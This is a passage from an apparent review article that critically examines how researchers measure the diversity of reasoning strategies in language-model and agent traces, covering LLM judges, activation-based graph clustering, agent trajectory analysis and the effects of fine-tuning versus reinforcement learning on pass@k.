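The judge handles unexpected wording better than keyword matching does, but it has to read every trace. A sample of only 16 traces per problem is also likely to miss rare strategies. Each trace gets a single label, which can't distinguish a "hex" trace that switches methods four times from one that uses a single method throughout.

Huang and colleagues summarise the groups with Simpson diversity, D = 1 − Σ p², where p is the share of correct traces in each group. D is the chance that two random draws from the correct traces use different strategies. D ranged from 0.10 to 0.22 across the three models, so by this judge's standards, correct traces for the same problem usually shared a strategy.

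Counting only correct traces can hide a strategy that often fails. In the earlier algebra example, strategy B usually fails, so D drops from 0.48 for all traces to 0.30 for the correct ones. The formula also gives low values when there are few correct traces. Two correct traces with different strategies give D = 0.5, even though they form the only possible pair and that pair differs. Differences in accuracy between the models could therefore affect the comparison.

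In the paper's main example, one model found the volume of a tetrahedron with the Cayley–Menger determinant, a formula based on the distances between the corners, and another used the fact that the tetrahedron fits inside a 4 × 5 × 8 box. The judge's instructions already include this exact pair of approaches as an example of different strategies, so the example doesn't show that the judge can tell them apart without help. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by a judge is partly subjective, and that they tested only one training run per method.

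### Styles of reasoning across many prompts

*The CoT Encyclopedia* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) classifies how a model reasons in general, instead of how it solves one problem. The team analysed responses from three reasoning models on three benchmarks, using a language model to propose 4,057 pairs of contrasting styles, such as "top-down" and "bottom-up". They embedded these descriptions, clustered them, and reduced them to six dimensions, including the type of reasoning and how the model verifies its work. A language model then assigned each response to one side of each dimension, which allows 2⁶ = 64 profiles.

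These profiles can describe a model's habits across thousands of questions, but they leave out the mathematical method. Both solutions to "hex" could get the same profile, while two traces that use the digit method could get different ones if only one checks its answer.

Human raters found 92–97% of the results reasonable, depending on the stage, compared with 51% for an older set of four fixed categories. Each of the four raters judged a separate 25 responses, so the ratings don't show whether people would agree. They also don't show whether other labels would have been reasonable.

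### Do traces form natural groups?

A judge asked to sort traces into groups will produce groups even if the traces have no clear divisions. *Learning How to Cube* (Erata, Kouteili et al., 2026) looked for divisions without a judge and found very weak ones. The researchers had trained a small model to help solve logical formulas with true-or-false variables. At each step, the model writes one to three sentences of reasoning and then chooses a variable. A solver then tries both values separately.

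The team took 2,000 of these traces, masked the numbers, and represented each trace by its words and two-word phrases, giving more weight to distinctive ones. A clustering algorithm then divided the traces into between 3 and 10 groups. To measure how well the groups separate, the team used the silhouette score, which for a single trace is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here a is a trace's average distance to the other traces in its group, and b is its average distance to traces in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The best average score was 0.088, with 10 groups. A trace with that score is only about 9% closer to its own group than to the nearest other one. The groups mostly reflected vocabulary, such as "high clause" or "positive" and "negative".

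This is only indirect evidence against strategy clustering. The traces came from many different formulas instead of one prompt, and a few sentences may be too short to contain a distinct strategy. Word counts can also miss similarities in meaning. The team tried at most ten groups, and a larger number might have separated the traces better.

People found these traces hard to classify too. Two experts labelled the main strategy in 50 of them, and their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.37, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.45 and 0.48 against the two experts. Its instructions contained five examples that two human annotators had agreed on. If those examples came from the same 50 traces, the judge's scores are too high.

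The study also shows why a stated strategy may not explain a choice. In 73.5% of 388 traces, the judge found reasoning about how often variables appear in the formula. The model's first choice was among the 10% most frequent variables 79% of the time, but so were 74% of random choices, because many variables were tied for the highest frequency. The choices therefore provide almost no evidence that the model was counting.

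*Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) found related problems in mathematics. Correct solutions to the same problem share a lot of text, such as the restated conditions and the final answer, whatever method they use. The median overlap in vocabulary was 61%. Small changes in wording or notation were enough to make two solutions with the same approach look further apart than solutions with different approaches. This happened both with a measure based on word pairs and with one based on embeddings. Such measures could usually tell a set of solutions with one approach from a set with two, but were much worse at telling two approaches from three.

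### When are two strategies different?

Lee and colleagues count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, how they set up the problem, or their viewpoint, such as using coordinates instead of classical geometry. To test this definition, two people each labelled the same 80 pairs of solutions. They agreed on 64 pairs, and the researchers settled the other 16 themselves.

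Their GPT-5.2 judge matched the final labels on 85% of pairs, which seems as good as a person. It agreed with the people on 62 of the 64 clear pairs but matched the researchers' decision on only 6 of the 16 disputed ones, which is no better than chance. The definition works well for clear cases but doesn't settle borderline ones.

A problem from Huang and colleagues' tests shows how hard a borderline case can be. Rotating a circle of radius 3 around an axis 6 units from its centre makes a torus, or ring. A sphere of radius 11, centred on the axis, can touch the torus in two ways, each along a circle. The task is to find the difference between the radii of those two circles.

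One trace takes a flat slice through the axis. The torus becomes a circle of radius 3 and the sphere becomes a circle of radius 11. When they touch, their centres are either 11 − 3 = 8 or 11 + 3 = 14 units apart. Similar triangles then give the two radii as 11 × 6/8 = 33/4 and 11 × 6/14 = 33/7, so the difference is 99/28.

Another trace keeps the surfaces in three dimensions and describes them with ρ, the distance from the axis, and z, the height:

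(ρ − 6)² + z² = 9 and ρ² + (z − h)² = 121

where h is the height of the sphere's centre. At the point of contact, the lines perpendicular to the two surfaces must coincide. This leads to ρ / |ρ − 6| = 11/3, which has the same two solutions, 33/4 and 33/7.

Huang and colleagues present these as different strategies, because one reduces the problem to two dimensions and the other works with surfaces in space. But the second trace can be seen as the first one written in algebra, since ρ and z are coordinates in the flat slice and the two equations describe the same two circles. The condition on the perpendicular lines means that the point of contact lies on the line through both centres, which is also why the similar triangles work.

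Whether this counts as one strategy or two depends on the grouping rule. Two other projects that use judges to reward varied solutions during training group them at very different levels of detail. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) instructs its judge to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are "completely distinct", regardless of differences in smaller steps. *Poly-EPO* (2026) uses a judge that groups solutions by both their overall strategy and the techniques used at key steps, although an arithmetic slip alone doesn't create a new group.

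| Rule | What makes a strategy different | Likely verdict on the torus traces |
|---|---|---|
| *Rewarding the Rare* | A completely distinct overall strategy | Same |
| Huang and colleagues | A different core representation or main tool | Different |
| Lee and colleagues | Different tools, setup or viewpoint | Different |
| *Poly-EPO* | A different overall strategy or key technique | Different |

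If 16 correct traces split evenly between the two routes, Simpson diversity would be 0 under the strictest rule and 0.5 under the others. Results from studies that use different rules are therefore not directly comparable.

Mathematicians and computer scientists have long had the same difficulty with proofs and programs. For his 1900 lecture on open problems, David Hilbert considered including the question of when two proofs are essentially the same. *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025) rejects two simple tests for programs: requiring the same output for every input is too coarse, because it would equate any two correct sorting methods, and requiring identical code is too fine, because adding a comment would create a new algorithm. An earlier paper with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2008), finds that existing formal definitions of equivalent proofs are also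 too fine to match intuition. *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* says that deciding whether two programs are the same algorithm is subjective.

The 2025 paper proposes measuring a distance between programs instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. A similar measure for traces could place the two torus solutions close together and the two "hex" methods further apart. Until a reliable measure exists, researchers can group the same traces by a coarse rule and then by a fine one, and check whether their conclusion holds under both.

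## Different routes to the same answer, and to the same agent task

Keywords, embeddings and judges all group traces by their text. Researchers who can run a model themselves can instead compare its internal activity as it writes. *SliceGraph* (Chen, Nian and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test whether correct traces for the same problem follow one route or several.

The study tested three open-weight models with 4 or 8 billion parameters on 318 problems from four mathematics competitions and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each of the 954 model-problem pairs has 64 traces, sampled at temperature 0.7.

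### From active neurons to a graph

A neuron is a small unit inside the model that produces a number, its activation, for every token. The method uses these activations to build a reasoning graph in four steps:

1. Cut each trace into slices of 256 tokens.
2. Represent each slice by the set of its most active neurons, ignoring exactly how active each one was.
3. Compare two slices by their Jaccard overlap, the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them.
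4. Link two slices if each is among the other's six nearest neighbours.

For example, if two sets of 500 neurons have 300 in common, they contain 700 different neurons in total, so their overlap is 300/700, or about 0.43. Step 4 limits each slice to six links, so a slice of generic text can't link to hundreds of others.

The average trace had about 10,200 tokens, or 40 slices, so 64 traces give roughly 2,550 slices. Each graph holds at most 2,600, and the team sampled the slices when there were more. Graphs for problems with unusually long traces therefore leave out part of the reasoning.

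### Shared trunks and branch points

Suppose that four traces, P, Q, R and S, solve x² − 5x + 6 = 0 in two slices each. All four restate the problem in their first slice, so P1, Q1, R1 and S1 all have links to one another. In the second slice, P and Q factor the equation, while R and S use the quadratic formula. P2 and Q2 link to each other and to P1, and R2 and S2 link to each other and to R1. The graph is a square with a triangle attached at two of its corners:

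| Block | Slices | Traces that visit it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared trunk | P1, Q1, R1, S1 | P, Q, R, S |
| Factoring | P1, P2, Q2 | P, Q |
| Formula | R1, R2, S2 | R, S |

Each block is a biconnected component, a group of nodes that stays connected if you remove any one of them and that can't be enlarged without losing this property. P1 and R1 each belong to two blocks, which makes them articulation points. Chen and colleagues treat these as branch points. Removing P1 would disconnect the factoring slices from the rest of the graph.

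A branch point is different from a forking point. The links show which slices are similar, not which came first, and trace Q gets from the trunk to the factoring block without containing P1. A branch point therefore doesn't show that the model made a choice there or that the answer distribution changed.

Two slices joined by a single link also form a component, but the team kept only components with at least three slices. This reduced the average number of blocks per graph from 575 to about 50.

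### Process families

To compare whole traces, the team listed the blocks that each one visits, ignoring order and repeat visits. They measured the overlap between two lists with another Jaccard formula, which weights each block by 1 divided by the share of traces that visit it. In the example, the trunk has a weight of 1 and the other two blocks each have a weight of 2. P and Q visit the same blocks, so their similarity is 1. P and R share only the trunk, so their similarity is 1/(1 + 2 + 2) = 0.2.

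The team then built a second network, whose nodes are the correct traces, and linked any two with a similarity of at least 0.05. The Louvain algorithm divides this network into groups, called process families. The algorithm searches for a division with high modularity, which is the share of links that fall inside groups minus the share expected if the links were random. Putting P and Q in one family and R and S in another gives a modularity of 0.21, compared with 0 for a single family. Two correct traces are "process isomers" if they reach the same answer but belong to different families. The name comes from chemistry, where isomers are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements.

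The weights make rare blocks very influential. Suppose two of the 64 traces both visit the trunk and a factoring block that half of the traces visit. If one of them also makes a digression that forms its own block, that block has a weight of 64, and the similarity between the two traces falls from 1 to 3/67, or 0.045, which is too low for a link. Real traces usually share more blocks than this, so one digression will matter less, but the rules allow a block made up of slices from a single trace.

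### How often correct traces split

Correct traces split into at least two families in 85.5% of the 954 combinations, and the average was 4.66 families. Within a typical combination, 76.6% of pairs of correct traces were process isomers.

Most of the combinations that didn't split had too few correct traces to compare. Only 834 combinations had enough, and 816 of those (98%) split. The 85.5% therefore mainly reflects how often the models solved the problems. If nearly every problem with enough correct traces has several families, we learn little about a particular problem from finding that its traces split.

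The share of pairs in different families is 0.77 here. This share is almost the same quantity as Simpson diversity, which Huang and colleagues, using a judge, estimated at only 0.10–0.22 for correct traces on AIME problems. The models and problems differ, but such a large gap suggests that a process family is a much narrower category than a strategy.

Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other models. At least two families appeared in 78.3% of problems for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, 89.6% for Qwen3-32B and 67.3% for Qwen2.5-Math-72B. They attribute the last figure to problems that Qwen2.5-Math-72B solves in nearly the same way every time. But each of those problems would have at least one family, and on HMMT, one of the competitions, the model averaged only 0.47 families per problem. At least 20 of the 30 HMMT problems must have had no families, almost certainly because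 the model produced few or no correct traces for them.

### What people saw in the families

Two outside annotators checked the blocks and the families without knowing how the method had grouped them. For the blocks, they read 72 pairs of slices, half from the same block and half from different blocks, and judged whether both slices were doing the same thing. One annotator's answers matched the graph on 89% of pairs and the other's on 90%, and the two almost always agreed.

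For the families, they read 77 pairs of correct traces and judged whether both used the same high-level strategy. The main annotator gave these answers:

| | Same strategy | Different strategy | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family (46 pairs) | 34 | 2 | 10 |
| Different families (31 pairs) | 11 | 10 | 10 |

Excluding uncertain pairs, traces from the same family used the same strategy 94.4% of the time, but traces from different families used different strategies only 47.6% of the time. Families are somewhat informative about strategy, since traces within a family were much more likely to share one, but a person would often see two families as versions of one method. In one pair that the annotators did separate, both traces reached the same answer, but one started by trying numbers and the other started from theory.

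If these rates held for all the problems, people would see different strategies in about 38% of pairs of correct traces, half the reported 76.6%. Even this may be too high, because the team chose eight cases with at least four families and five branch points each. The estimate is imprecise, since the 47.6% comes from only 21 pairs. The annotators may also have missed some differences, because they saw at most 15,000 characters of each trace, which is about half the average length or less.

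### More traces, more families

The number of families depends heavily on the number of correct traces. To measure this, the team repeatedly drew small samples of correct traces from each combination:

| Correct traces | Average families | Combinations with at least two | Pairs in different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.3 | 82.1% | 58.2% |
| 8 | 3.3 | 99.7% | 69.6% |
| 16 | 4.4 | 100% | 75.2% |

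With four traces, the average family has fewer than two members. With 16, every combination splits into more than one family, so a count of families means little unless the number of traces is also given. A model that solves a problem more often will tend to have more families for that problem, even if its reasoning is no more varied. The number of families grows more slowly in larger samples, and the team estimates that 64 traces cover 95% of the families they would find with 256.

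The method finds several families fairly consistently, but it doesn't consistently group the same traces together. In another test, the team built each graph from 32 traces, placed the other 32 on it, and compared the resulting families with those from the full set. Correct traces still split into several families 91% of the time, but the median agreement between the two groupings was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical groups.

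### Groups in noise

The repeatable answer may reflect Louvain more than the reasoning, because Louvain will divide almost any network. In *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules*, Vazquez (2025) found that Louvain split every simulated network with ten or more nodes into at least two groups, even after random rewiring. High modularity doesn't prove that the groups are real either. In *Scalable detection of statistically significant communities and hierarchies, using message-passing for modularity*, Zhang and Moore (2014) reported a modularity of 0.391 for the best division they found in a purely random network, but only 0.333 for the true division of a network that contained real groups.

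Chen and colleagues therefore rewired their networks at random, keeping the number of links each trace had. The real networks had far higher modularity than the rewired ones, with a median difference of 35.5 standard deviations. The standard deviation is very imprecise because it comes from only three rewirings, but the links are clearly not random.

This control can't distinguish separate families from gradual variation. Suppose correct traces range smoothly from almost pure algebra to almost pure trial and error. Each trace would resemble its neighbours, so Louvain would cut the range into groups even though it has no gaps. Rewiring would destroy the pattern and lower the modularity, so the groups would pass the test. In Vazquez's ring-shaped networks, for example, all the nodes are of the same type, yet even stricter algorithms than Louvain found groups in the larger rings and none in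 the rewired versions.

The team also tried other ways of dividing its networks. Greedy modularity gave similar results, but it optimises the same quantity as Louvain. Label propagation, which doesn't use modularity, collapsed the families. The team dismisses that result as a failure of the algorithm, but it could also mean that the networks have no clear divisions.

Louvain's resolution setting, which controls how readily it splits a network, also has a large effect. The share of pairs that fall into different families is 37% at a resolution of 0.5, 77% at the team's choice of 1.0, and 92% at 2.0. Chen and colleagues describe the low setting as too coarse and the high ones as too fine, but no one can know which setting is right without an independent count of routes.

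Some evidence favours real differences between families. The team compared how traces from different families move between types of block, for example from a shared trunk to a region near the end. In 80.9% of the combinations they tested, the families differed more than 95% of random regroupings did, compared with about 5% expected by chance. Some of this difference is built in, because the blocks a trace visits also determine its family.

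The team also marked the blocks that correct traces visit unusually often and called the highest-scoring ones high-value cores. They treat the number of cores as a description, not as evidence of separate regions of success, because a similar control produced disconnected cores even more often. The cores fell into several disconnected parts in 67.6% of the combinations tested with the real labels, and 85.4% of the time when the team shuffled which traces were labeled correct.

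### Neurons or text?

Chen and colleagues tested whether their method needed neurons by replacing each neuron set with an embedding of the slice's text from MiniLM, a small embedding model. Only 21 of the 954 combinations produced a usable set of blocks. They attribute the failure to all the embeddings being similar, because every slice is about the same problem.

That explanation is incomplete, because the neighbour rule uses only the ranking of similarities, not their size. Even if all the similarities were between 0.90 and 0.92, each slice would still have six nearest neighbours. A more likely cause is that a few generic slices are close to many others, which leaves few mutual pairs. The failure is also limited to one embedding model and to slices of 256 tokens, which can contain several ideas. Tyagi and colleagues used much shorter chunks on short puzzles, and most of their text clusters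 made sense.

Chen and colleagues also compressed the neuron data to 50 dimensions before comparing slices. For one model, this reduced the average number of families from 5.14 to 3.38, which they count as a loss of structure. But the extra families in the uncompressed version could be fragments of larger ones, and the annotators judged only families from that version.

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence that activations track the solution method in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*. They had eight open-weight models solve 3,800 mathematics problems, then clustered the solutions once by vocabulary and once by activations and related measurements. A single topic accounted for more than 70% of the solutions in 81.8% of the vocabulary clusters, but only 36.9% of the activation clusters. Two language-model judges found a specific common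 approach in 82% and 77% of the activation clusters, compared with 6% and 11% of control groups from the same source.

They also asked the models to solve 50 of the problems in different ways. Depending on the model, the requested approaches fell into more than one cluster for 60–96% of problems. For seven of the eight models, 70–84% of paraphrased prompts stayed in the original cluster. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts problems and the second counts prompts. Each problem had two paraphrases, so if the paraphrases changed cluster independently, at least one would do so for 29–51% of problems. Changing the approach still had more effect than changing the wording, but by less than the reported figures suggest.

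Most of this evidence compares solutions to different problems, where vocabulary reflects the topic. When every trace answers the same prompt, the topic is constant, so the text may be more useful. The activation clusters also overlapped considerably, with an average silhouette score of 0.20.

Internal activity near the end of a trace can also reflect the answer instead of the route. *Right Makes Might* (2026) compared ten traces for each of 1,000 mathematics problems. Just before the model began its final answer, pairs of correct traces had more similar internal states than other pairs. When the model was about to write the digits, the states of correct traces were nearly identical. Different routes may converge by this point, but the states could also be similar because correct traces are about to produce the same text.

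### The same method for agents

An AI agent works on a task by taking actions, such as running a command or editing a file, and reading the results. *TraceGraph* (Nian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the graph method to agents. Each step is one action and its result, described by a set of labels instead of a set of neurons. The labels record details such as the tool, the type of command, any error or passed test, the file, and whether the step came early, midway or late in the run. Rare labels count for more, so two steps that hit the same error in the same file count as more similar than two that only read something. The method requires no access to the model's internals, but it leaves out the agent's reasoning.

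The data contain 7,329 runs by five models on 427 tasks. Each model made at most about four runs per task, too few for a useful graph. The team therefore pooled all the models' runs on each task, about 17 on average, and compared the models only after building the graph. The typical graph had 16 blocks.

They then scored each block by how well the runs that visited it turned out:

score = (successful runs + ½) / (all runs + 1) − average success rate on the task

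If 40% of runs on a task succeed, a block visited by four runs scores 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 if all four succeed and 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 if only one does. After spreading the scores between neighbouring blocks, the team called blocks in the top quarter of positive scores *productive cores* and those in the bottom quarter of negative scores *traps*. A run has *access* if it reaches a core, and it makes a *repair* if it enters a trap and later reaches a core.

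One task was to fix a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. It comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark in which agents fix reported bugs in open-source software. A DeepSeek-R1 run left a low-scoring region and returned to a core, a Gemini 2.5 Flash run went directly to the core, and a Qwen3-Next run moved back and forth between two blocks without leaving them.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often each event occurred in successful runs than in failed ones. MCPBench has graded scores, so its row uses a weighted version of the same comparison.

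| Benchmark | Type of task | Access | Entering a trap | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | Fixing software | +77 | +7 | +11 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | +69 | −12 | +1 |
| τ²-bench | Following policies while using software tools | +52 | −40 | +3 |
| Search | Answering questions from the web | +47 | +1 | +3 |
| MCPBench | Combining many tools | +22 | −17 | +2 |

Nian and colleagues conclude that agents need to avoid traps on τ²-bench and to recover from them on SWE-bench. Avoiding traps may matter more on τ²-bench because a wrong change there is hard to undo.

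The access figures are partly circular, because the outcomes of these same runs determined which blocks count as cores. A successful run raises the score of every block it visits. The repair figures have a similar problem, since a successful run usually reaches a core and counts as a repair if it visited a trap first. The +7 for SWE-bench may be the most informative figure, because successful runs entered traps at least about as often as failed ones, even though traps are defined as places where runs tend to fail.

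The same circularity affects comparisons between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 reached cores about 10 percentage points more often than the average model on the same tasks, and Qwen3-Next about 9 points less often. A more accurate model would tend to score higher on access even if it worked the same way as the others. Leaving each run out when scoring the blocks it visits would reduce this.

### Do cores and traps make sense to people?

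Two annotators from the project checked the graphs and judged steps from the same block to be similar 84.8% of the time, compared with 40.2% for steps from different blocks. They also saw a change of strategy or phase at 82 of 100 branch points, 4.6 times the rate for random consecutive steps. Some of these changes may only reflect a run moving from one part to another, since the labels include the time of each step.

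The difference between cores and traps was less clear. The annotators saw productive work in only 17 of 50 cores, compared with 8 of 50 traps. They described 36% of the traps as exploration. In one, the agent read scattered parts of a file without settling on a fix. So a trap often precedes failure, but it isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Equal scores, different ways of working

A much larger study supports the idea that agents with similar success rates can work differently. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, analysed 143,209 runs on software tasks. They found 60 pairs of agents that used the same surrounding software and had success rates within one percentage point. They compared the agents in each pair on six measures, including the number of actions, the share spent exploring and the number of tests.

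All 60 pairs differed on at least two measures, and 58 differed on at least three. When Badertdinov and Golubev split a single agent's runs in half, the halves differed on three or more measures only 0.8% of the time. This is a more direct control than rewiring a network because it measures how much two sets of runs from the same agent differ. Two agents with equal success rates may have solved different tasks, but in selected cases the differences persisted on tasks that both agents solved every time.

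The software around a model also changes its workflow. Claude Opus 4.7 used a dedicated editing tool for 37% of its edits in one setup and 92% in another. Nian and colleagues' labels include the tool's name, so a model making the same change in two setups could appear to follow different routes. Badertdinov and Golubev avoid some of this problem by translating commands into general actions such as searching, editing and testing. Their translation agreed with a panel of language models on 82% of actions.

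All these comparisons lose much of the order of events. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) keeps that order by aligning two runs action by action and marking the stretches that are missing from one or occur in a different order. This makes individual differences easier to find, but the method compares only two runs at a time.

### Intervening at a trap

Nian and colleagues also tested whether traps could help agents solve more tasks. They built a detector that compares an agent's current step with steps from earlier traps, and ran it on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. They used three models that had not contributed to the graphs: Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When an agent was about to edit a file or submit its work and the step resembled a trap, the team saved its workspace and conversation and tried three continuations from that point:

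- *Baseline:* continue at temperature 0.6.
- *Higher temperature:* continue at temperature 0.9.
- *Note:* keep the original temperature but add a message telling the agent to reread the error, find the smallest relevant piece of code and make one minimal change.

The detector produced 616 complete comparisons. The baseline solved 40.4% of them, the higher temperature 43.5% and the note 42.9%. The higher temperature therefore solved 19 more cases than the baseline. If every other run stayed the same, this would raise the success rate across all 1,500 attempts by only 1.3 percentage points.

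The evidence for an improvement is modest. The reported p-value for the higher temperature is 0.016, but it comes from a one-sided test for improvement. A two-sided test would give about 0.03, and correcting for testing two interventions would raise that to about 0.06. The 95% confidence interval for the higher temperature is a gain of 0.3 to 5.9 points, and the interval for the note includes zero.

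The note worked best for Qwen (+4.7 points), while the higher temperature worked best for GLM (+4.6) and DeepSeek (+3.4). With about 200 tasks per model, such differences could easily be due to chance. The note can also do harm. On one Django task, it led GLM to write a fix that focused on the immediate example and broke three previously passing tests. Both other continuations solved the task.

A more basic gap is that the team reports no interventions at randomly chosen steps. A higher temperature may help an agent at many points in a run, not only near a trap. Applying the same change at random edits would show whether the moments identified using the graph are especially useful times to intervene.

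## How training changes the range of reasoning

The number of routes a model takes to an answer depends partly on its training. Two training methods are common for reasoning models. *Supervised fine-tuning* on reasoning traces trains the model to give a higher probability to each next token in a collection of worked solutions, usually from a stronger model. In *reinforcement learning with checkable rewards*, the model writes its own traces and a program checks the final answers. Training raises the probability of traces like those that reached correct answers and lowers it for traces like those that didn't.

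### Four versions of the same model

In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2025) compared a base model with versions trained with fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. They used public models from the Qwen2.5 family at three sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each version generated 256 traces for every problem in three American mathematics competitions.

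To count routes, the team grouped whole traces by their text. Their similarity measure, chrF, compares short sequences of characters, so "add" and "adding" partly match. If P is the share of the first trace's sequences that also occur in the second, and R is the share of the second trace's sequences that also occur in the first, the score is

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

The result depends on which trace comes first, so the team averaged the results from both orders. They then merged groups of traces as long as the average similarity between two groups was at least 60 out of 100. They did this separately for right and wrong traces, and counted each remaining cluster as one route.

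To look more closely, the team split the traces into sentences and computed an embedding for each. They then used k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group the sentences from all four versions into 2,000 clusters, which became the nodes of a reasoning graph. As in Tyagi and colleagues' graphs, links join consecutive steps. Because the versions share nodes, the team could compare how often each version used a given kind of step.

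### Fewer wrong routes, but also fewer right ones

Reinforcement learning greatly reduced the number of wrong routes, whether it started from the base model or the fine-tuned one, but it also removed some right routes. Fine-tuning added right routes but kept many wrong ones. Matsutani and colleagues conclude that developers do well to fine-tune first because fine-tuning adds new solutions and reinforcement learning then removes wrong ones. The exceptions were Llama-3.1-8B, which had more right routes after reinforcement learning, and the 14-billion-parameter fine-tuned model, which barely changed on two of the three competitions.

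Higher accuracy alone may explain part of the main result. If accuracy on a problem rises from 20% to 50%, the 256 traces include about 128 wrong ones instead of 205. These may form fewer clusters even if the model makes the same variety of mistakes. Similarly, a more accurate fine-tuned model has more right traces to divide into clusters. The loss of right routes under reinforcement learning is better evidence of narrowing, because it happened even though the training generally produced more right traces.

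The reasoning graphs showed the same contrast. The team ranked the nodes from most to least visited and found that visits fell roughly exponentially with rank. Reinforcement learning made the decline about 2.5 times as steep, while fine-tuning made it about a third as steep. If visits to the base model's nodes fell tenfold every 500 ranks, they would fall tenfold every 200 ranks after reinforcement learning and every 1,500 after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, the model thus relied heavily on a small set of steps, most of which the base model already used. Fine-tuning changed the mix of steps much more.

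Differences in length complicate this comparison. Fine-tuned models wrote much longer traces, and a larger body of text contains more rare steps, which can flatten the curve by itself. The two smaller base models and their reinforced versions were also limited to 4,096 tokens, while the other models could write up to 16,000. The team didn't control for differences in training data either.

### Pass@k and the cost of a lost route

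Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k independent traces gives the right answer. For a problem that a model solves with probability p, it is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. If c of n sampled traces are right, researchers estimate pass@k as

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k traces from n.

Suppose that a benchmark has two problems, and that reinforcement learning helps with the easier one but nearly eliminates the only right route to the harder one:

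| | Base model | Reinforced model |
|---|---|---|
| Easier problem, chance per trace | 20% | 80% |
| Harder problem, chance per trace | 1% | 0.01% |
| Pass@1 | 10.5% | 40.0% |
| Pass@10 | 49.4% | 50.0% |
| Pass@256 | 96.2% | 51.3% |

The reinforced model is nearly four times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model does better with 11 or more attempts. With 256 attempts, both models almost certainly solve the easier problem. The base model also has a 92% chance of solving the harder one, compared with 2.5% for the reinforced model.

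Losing a correct route doesn't always lower pass@k, which depends only on the total probability of a right answer. Suppose a model solves a problem by two routes, with probabilities of 30% and 10%, and training changes these to 90% and 0%. The total rises from 40% to 90%, so pass@k rises at every k. Matsutani and colleagues say that lost correct routes explain why base models overtake models trained with reinforcement learning at large k. This is plausible, but their cluster counts don't establish it, since losing a route lowers pass@k only if the remaining correct routes don't make up for it.

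Some reported crossovers may not be real. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) found that the token limit can decide the result. At about 8,000 tokens, one base model hit the limit in 30.6% of its traces and its reinforcement-trained version in 12.2%, and unfinished traces counted as wrong. The curves didn't cross at this limit. They crossed at 16,000 tokens, but the crossing was statistically clear only at 32,000. On 1,060 new competition problems with the highest limit, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model between 11 and 63 attempts, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss.

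Yang also trained several versions of one base model and tested them on 3,000 new problems. All four versions trained with reinforcement learning fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096. The fine-tuned version stayed ahead of the base model throughout. These results support the contrast that Matsutani and colleagues drew, using versions that share a starting point and a comparison that doesn't rely on text similarity.

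In Yang's analysis of the public models, the loss at large k came from only 2–3% of the problems that the base model had solved. On these problems, the model trained with reinforcement learning kept giving the same wrong answer. Reinforcement learning made hard problems easier on average, so it didn't simply trade worse results on hard problems for better results on easy ones.

Longer training can lower pass@k at large k while barely improving pass@1. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) extended reinforcement learning from 5 to 20 passes through the training data. On two difficult benchmarks, pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

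The same study found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. The base model may already have been able to solve some of them, since a model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 46% chance of failing 256 times in a row. But when the team updated the model only on problems where none of eight training traces reached the right answer, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend the range of problems a model can solve, even if the usual procedure often reduces it.

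### Does a longer solution count as a new route?

With a text measure such as chrF, a longer trace can look like a new method. Suppose one trace has 2,000 characters, and another repeats it exactly and then adds 8,000 characters of checking. In one direction, precision is 1 and recall is 0.2, which gives a score of 24. In the other direction, the two values swap and the score is 56. The average is 40, below the threshold of 60, so the two traces would count as separate routes. This matters for fine-tuned models because their traces are longer and often include checks.

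Wording can also affect similarity scores. Matsutani and colleagues print the openings of two traces on a geometry problem, both produced after fine-tuning. The traces have a similarity of only about 30, yet both openings restate the problem, note that two tangents have equal length, and consider using the power of a point or coordinates. The traces may well diverge later, but they could score this low even if they didn't.

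The team found the same overall pattern when they varied their methods, so the results don't depend on one particular setting. They replaced chrF with BLEU, which compares sequences of words, and tried other similarity thresholds. For the graphs, they used 1,000 and 3,000 clusters, a different distance measure and another embedding model. But BLEU, like chrF, is sensitive to length and wording, and none of these checks compares equal amounts of text.

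Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, avoided the problem by choosing a task with a known set of solutions. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 or as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. A solver listed every correct solution, counting trivial reorderings, such as 7 × 4 for 4 × 7, as the same solution. Zhou and Li then measured coverage, the share of these solutions that a model found in 320 traces. Unlike the number of process families, the number of possible solutions doesn't change with the number of traces.

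They followed two models with 3 billion parameters, trained with two common reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO:

| | PPO, early | PPO, late | GRPO, early | GRPO, late |
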